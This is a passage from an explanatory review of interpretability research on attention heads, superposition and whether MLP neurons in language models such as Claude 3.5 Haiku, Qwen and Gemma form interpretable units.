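| 10 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 20 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

Each head moves along a straight line, but the sum turns a corner, and the dot product is largest in the middle.

Roughly, each head in Haiku's first layer attends only to the last line break for the first $s$ tokens of a line, then gradually spreads its attention over up to $r$ recent tokens, where $s$ and $r$ differ between heads. A token averages about four characters, so a head that attends fully to the line break writes an estimate of the line's length so far of about $4s$ characters, and one that no longer attends to it writes about $4(s+r)$. For $s = 4$ and $r = 8$, these estimates are 16 and 48. The head then corrects its estimate if the recent tokens are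 unusually long or short.

Each of these heads writes along nearly a single direction. Together, the five most important heads explain 93% of the variation in the count ($R^2 = 0.93$), and 11 heads from the first two layers explain 97%. The second-layer heads refine the first layer's estimate.

Other heads compare the count with the line width, which the model stores at the line breaks. Their query and key weights rotate the curve for the count relative to the curve for the width, so that a count matches a slightly larger width. Each head therefore attends to the line break when the line is nearly full, whatever the line width. One layer has three such heads with different offsets. The first produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the other two do not, so the sum of all three distinguishes these cases.

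For the last step, the model stores the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the time.

The researchers also used the heads' other functions to predict an error by the model. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@" in lists of code changes, where the marker can be a reason to restart the count. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction, although the line's length hadn't changed. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code.

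It is less clear how general the curves are. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for them in Gemma and Qwen models on four other tasks, including bracket depth and indentation. They found the curves when a single token determines the quantity, but found higher-dimensional or incoherent representations when the model has to combine information from several positions. Counting characters also requires combining information from several positions, so Haiku's clean curve may not be typical.

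Luger and colleagues don't count the line-breaking heads as an example of attention superposition, because each head is interpretable on its own. Sparse dictionary features divide the curve into ten overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, but all ten describe a single quantity, the character count. Because the ten features share six dimensions, they look like superposition, and Gurnee and colleagues note that their overlaps can be seen as interference. This sharing is in the residual stream, though, and doesn't show that the layer has more attentional features than heads.

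### Has anyone found attention superposition in a real model?

In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence of attention superposition" in an 18-layer model. Their main evidence was that transcoder features restricted to one head described a layer less well than unrestricted ones. A year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some attentional features are spread over several heads but had no confirmed example in a real large language model. The two groups overlap, since Jermyn, Luger and Batson worked on both articles.

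The statements are compatible, because an average over many features can suggest a phenomenon without a single case that anyone understands. But the later article is more cautious and raises doubts about whether the existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture anything that happens in real heads. The 2025 evidence relied partly on the connection between the toy model and real heads, since transcoders mix attention patterns in the same way as the toy model. Jermyn and colleagues had also tried to replace a layer with many simple heads, which could have shown the attentional features directly. They found some interpretable heads but could not get the training to work well.

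The weight-based study, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, uses "attention head superposition" differently again, only for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it distributes them across. It notes that this may not happen in general. The study finds that most query and key subcomponents have weight in every head, and it claims that heads share computations, which *HeadVis* doesn't deny.

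| Work | Model | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jermyn and colleagues | 18 layers | Do features that combine heads describe a layer better? | Yes |
| *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* | 4 layers, 67 million parameters | Do simple parts of the weights cross heads? | Usually |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Do several heads compute one quantity together? | Yes |
| Luger and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Is there a behaviour that makes sense only across heads? | No confirmed example |

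None of these answers establishes that a layer holds more attentional features than its heads can carry exactly. Luger and colleagues hope to find a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when a few heads are considered together, and even that might not establish it. Two exact algorithms in toy models come close to this description. In Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition, two heads have opposite attention patterns that cancel, and each is misleading without the other. In Anthropic's two-head solution for skip-trigrams, both heads can take part in every trigram. A similar finding in a language model would confirm that the computation is distributed, but researchers would still have to test whether it involves superposition.

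The lack of an example is also only weak evidence that none exists. Luger and colleagues have so far studied one pair of tokens at a time, which hides any rule that depends on competition between tokens, such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". Anthropic's skip-trigram algorithm depends on this kind of rule. Luger and colleagues also suggest that an attentional feature could be hidden in the weak activity of many heads that each look interpretable when strongly active.

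In June 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version of the tool that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so more people can now search those heads. Studies published since May 2026 add evidence about what heads do but don't supply the missing example.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) labels the singular vectors of each head separately and finds different meanings within one head. For example, one pair of vectors connects holiday words such as "pumpkin" with seasonal events such as "Halloween". This supports the view that a head can perform several functions. However, a single head's singular vectors can't show superposition, because they are orthogonal and never outnumber the head's dimensions.

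*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classifies all 1,024 attention heads in Mistral-7B by where they attend in passages from four novels. Excluding attention sinks, which are tokens where heads put attention they don't otherwise use, nearly half of the heads mainly read distant content, and most of the others mainly move information locally. This classification doesn't show whether the heads depend on one another.

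The closest candidate for a computation spread across heads comes from *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which studies how a model assembles a word from several tokens. The researchers copied the outputs of selected heads from one run into another and measured how much of the difference between the runs this removed. Copying head 27 of an early layer removed 17%, and copying heads 24 and 28 together removed 7%. Copying all three removed 39%, considerably more than the 24% obtained by adding those two results.

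The three heads have a joint effect, but they needn't perform different parts of one computation. Their outputs all point weakly towards the embedding of the complete word, so they may write similar signals that a later layer adds up. Suppose head 27 contributes 2, the other two together contribute 1.5, and a later neuron subtracts a threshold of 1. The neuron then outputs 1 for head 27 alone, 0.5 for the other two and 2.5 for all three, which is close to the measured proportions.

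## Are MLP neurons aligned with what the network computes?

An attention head has no nonlinearity that ties its values to particular coordinates, but an MLP neuron does. In most recent language models, a neuron takes two dot products with the residual stream $x$, passes one of them (the gate) through a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU, and multiplies the results. It then writes along a fixed direction $d_n$:

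$$h_n = \text{SiLU}(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_n h_n\, d_n$$

Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, a rotation that mixes two neurons generally changes what the layer computes. Multiplying $u_n$ by a number and dividing $d_n$ by the same number is harmless, but it keeps the neurons separate. By contrast, any invertible 64 by 64 matrix can mix a head's values without changing what the head computes, as long as the output weights undo the mixing. Neurons are therefore the strongest candidates for units that line up with features.

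The activation $h_n$ can be positive or negative. If the gate's dot product is 3, SiLU turns it into 2.86. Multiplying this by 2 gives 5.7, so the neuron writes along $d_n$. Multiplying it by −2 instead gives −5.7, so the neuron writes in the opposite direction. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often study them separately, because they can have different functions.

### Why researchers turned to learned features

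A privileged basis doesn't guarantee alignment, and early evidence suggested that neurons often mixed unrelated features. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2023, an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread concluded that the neuron isn't a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in its small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, as Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026. Chan cites automatic explanations of GPT-2 neurons that worked for only 1.7% of the neurons.

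In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that single neurons had not revealed, which filled gaps among the known ones. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic features.

But autoencoders lose part of the original computation. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in July 2024 that inserting one of the best available autoencoders into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neurons have no such reconstruction error, since they are part of the model.

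### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with autoencoder features on subject–verb agreement. For example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference and fixed all but the highest-ranked ones at their average activation. If the remaining neurons form a good circuit, the preference should survive, and it should disappear when those neurons are fixed instead. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Circuits made of autoencoder features had to be about the same size.

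Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after the activations $h_n$ are multiplied by the directions $d_n$. These coordinates aren't a privileged basis. A single active neuron usually changes almost all of them, so one unit of computation can look like thousands. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoders.

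The sentences in this test follow four templates, and grammatical number is a simple variable. In a harder task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues used their method to select 257 neurons, then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

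These interventions show that some neurons have the functions their descriptions suggest. They are weaker evidence about the other 234 neurons, because the researchers chose the 23 partly for their descriptions. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Was superposition the wrong explanation?

Cammarata makes the broader claim that superposition never explained the tangled neurons of InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah had found the best-known example supporting superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

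In this account, architectural problems made the late layers of InceptionV1 messy, and weak interpretability tools made them look worse. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained model's last layer.

Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular types of car. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated features to share them, these networks should have had the most arbitrary mixtures of features. The result is good evidence against superposition in these image models, though it doesn't directly test language models.

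The missing curve detectors that Gorton found show that the neurons of the original InceptionV1 weren't a complete list of its features, but they aren't necessarily evidence of superposition. Orientation is continuous, so a detector for an orientation between those of two neurons may simply combine the two. The ten overlapping features for Haiku's character count similarly divide up a single quantity.

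Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata also argues that many apparent mixtures grow out of one original function during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as a single function. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about other voyages. Counting these weak responses makes its function look broader, and Cammarata accepts that the percentage changes with the threshold for counting them.

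### Sparse neurons and their descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping only the 320 with the strongest activations (7.8%) raised the prediction loss by 2.9%.

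Whether 2.9% is small depends on how much training it takes to lower the loss by that much. Bushnaq argues for converting such increases in loss into lost compute, because lowering an already low loss takes a lot of compute. In the small model from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a rise of about 5% was equivalent to losing almost three quarters of the training. The conversion differs between models, but the weak activations in Qwen may still matter more than one would think from the percentage.

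Sparse activity also doesn't rule out superposition. Each input strongly activates only a few neurons in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, but the network probably still computes in superposition. What the neurons do is therefore more informative than how many are active.

To get this evidence, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation and how later ones used its output. They grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had just one mode, or one that accounted for the overwhelming share of their effect. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons and tested them:

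- Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that could be repaired. This test covered only strong activations.
- The agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

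Random text makes the first test fairly easy. A description such as "mentions Colorado" could score well even if the neuron also responded to Utah. The simulation is harder because it has to predict the activation at each token. Tigges and colleagues describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic, having more than one meaning.

### What a neuron writes

A neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still have the same effect on the output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron is active in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the token "John". An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name.

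Luger and colleagues argued that if a neuron responds equally to two unrelated things, other neurons have to resolve the ambiguity. That isn't necessary for the "John" neuron, because both texts require the same output.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The Jacobian here is a table of derivatives describing how small changes in the residual stream affect the model's later output. Averaging it over many token positions gives one linear map per layer, which translates a direction into the concepts it promotes. Anthropic had reported in October 2026 that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, so individual readings may be unreliable.

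In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that never does this could still contribute unrelated concepts in different texts, so the result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one function.

They also addressed the objection that representations change between layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

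Facts were still distributed across neurons, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. At detecting harmful text, these neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples but better than keyword search.

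### Larger models and unfamiliar text

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons must stay active per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts or router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

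| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even the lower figure is almost three times the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues reported. Part of the difference is that their figure excludes a shared expert that processes every token, whose neurons they all left active. Including those neurons raises the share kept under their rule to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

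The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron there will seem to respond mainly to legal text, even if it would respond to many other kinds of text. inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models by grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, which suggests much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The test did not include the model Tigges and colleagues used, whose router's choices depend much less on which token it receives.

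These results weaken the claim that a large model is easy to understand as a whole, since explaining one prediction may involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, but they don't contradict the claim that most individual neurons are readable. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

A different objection concerns the texts used in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that explanations should also work on unfamiliar inputs, because interpretability is meant to help with unexpected behaviour. testingthewaters proposes testing them on gibberish, jailbreaks, strange tokens that cause models to malfunction, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron could have one clear function on ordinary text and another on a jailbreak, and a description based only on ordinary text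 would miss the second.

As of early December 2026, neither critical post had received any comments, so Goodfire had not replied there.

### Distributed over readable neurons

Shone and Dunlap's result on facts separates two properties that are easy to confuse. Suppose three neurons help a model name the author of the fourth Gospel by adding to the scores of four names:

| Neuron | John | Peter | Mark | Luke |
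|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name "John" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apostles | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gospel authors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Switching off any one neuron leaves "John" in the lead, but switching off the first two produces a three-way tie. The computation is distributed, but each neuron has a clear meaning, and there are no more concepts than neurons. By contrast, the neurons in Chan's multiplication network can be interpreted only in the rotated coordinates $x+y$ and $x-y$.

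The modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues lies between these cases. Researchers can sort most of its neurons by frequency, but describing each neuron correctly would not explain how the model combines them into the sine and cosine of the sum.

A network can also have readable neurons and use superposition elsewhere. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons that write to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so their output directions can't all be orthogonal. If the neurons' meanings are independent, the stream holds them in superposition even when every neuron has a single function. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed could contain other features, since the descriptions mainly cover strong activations.

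### Why this doesn't settle the case of attention heads

The argument for neurons as natural units relies on each neuron having its own nonlinearity. A head's values have no such nonlinearity, and some heads can exchange content without changing the output. A high share of readable neurons therefore gives little reason to expect a high share of readable heads.

The neuron studies also don't test how computation is split across attention heads. Tigges and colleagues define a neuron as a unit of an MLP layer. When Arora and colleagues estimate how much one neuron affects another, they treat the attention weights as constants. Their method can show that a neuron at "Dallas" influences a neuron at a later token, but not why heads attended to "Dallas" or whether the influence required several heads together.

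A readable neuron may depend on several heads at once. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) studies first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small that spread their attention widely and whose scores depend only weakly on content. A head's attention weight for a token is $e^{s}/Z$, where $s$ is the token's score and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{s}$ over all tokens. For these heads, $Z$ hardly changes between texts with a similar mix of words, so Gibson could estimate it from one sample text.

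With $Z$ fixed, each earlier token $t$ adds a roughly constant amount to a neuron's input. Leaving aside position and normalisation, this amount is

$$c(t) = \sum_h \frac{e^{s_h(t)}}{Z_h}\; w \cdot W^h_{OV}\, x_t,$$

where $w$ contains the neuron's input weights and $h$ runs over the heads. Gibson used this approximation to find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to the surrounding context.

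The formula adds up the heads' contributions before the neuron applies its nonlinearity. Suppose a neuron detects French text because every French word adds 0.5 to its input. One head could supply the whole 0.5 in one network, while in another network one head supplies 0.8 and a second supplies −0.3. The neuron would respond identically and have the same description in both networks, so you couldn't tell from the description whether a single head supplies the 0.5.
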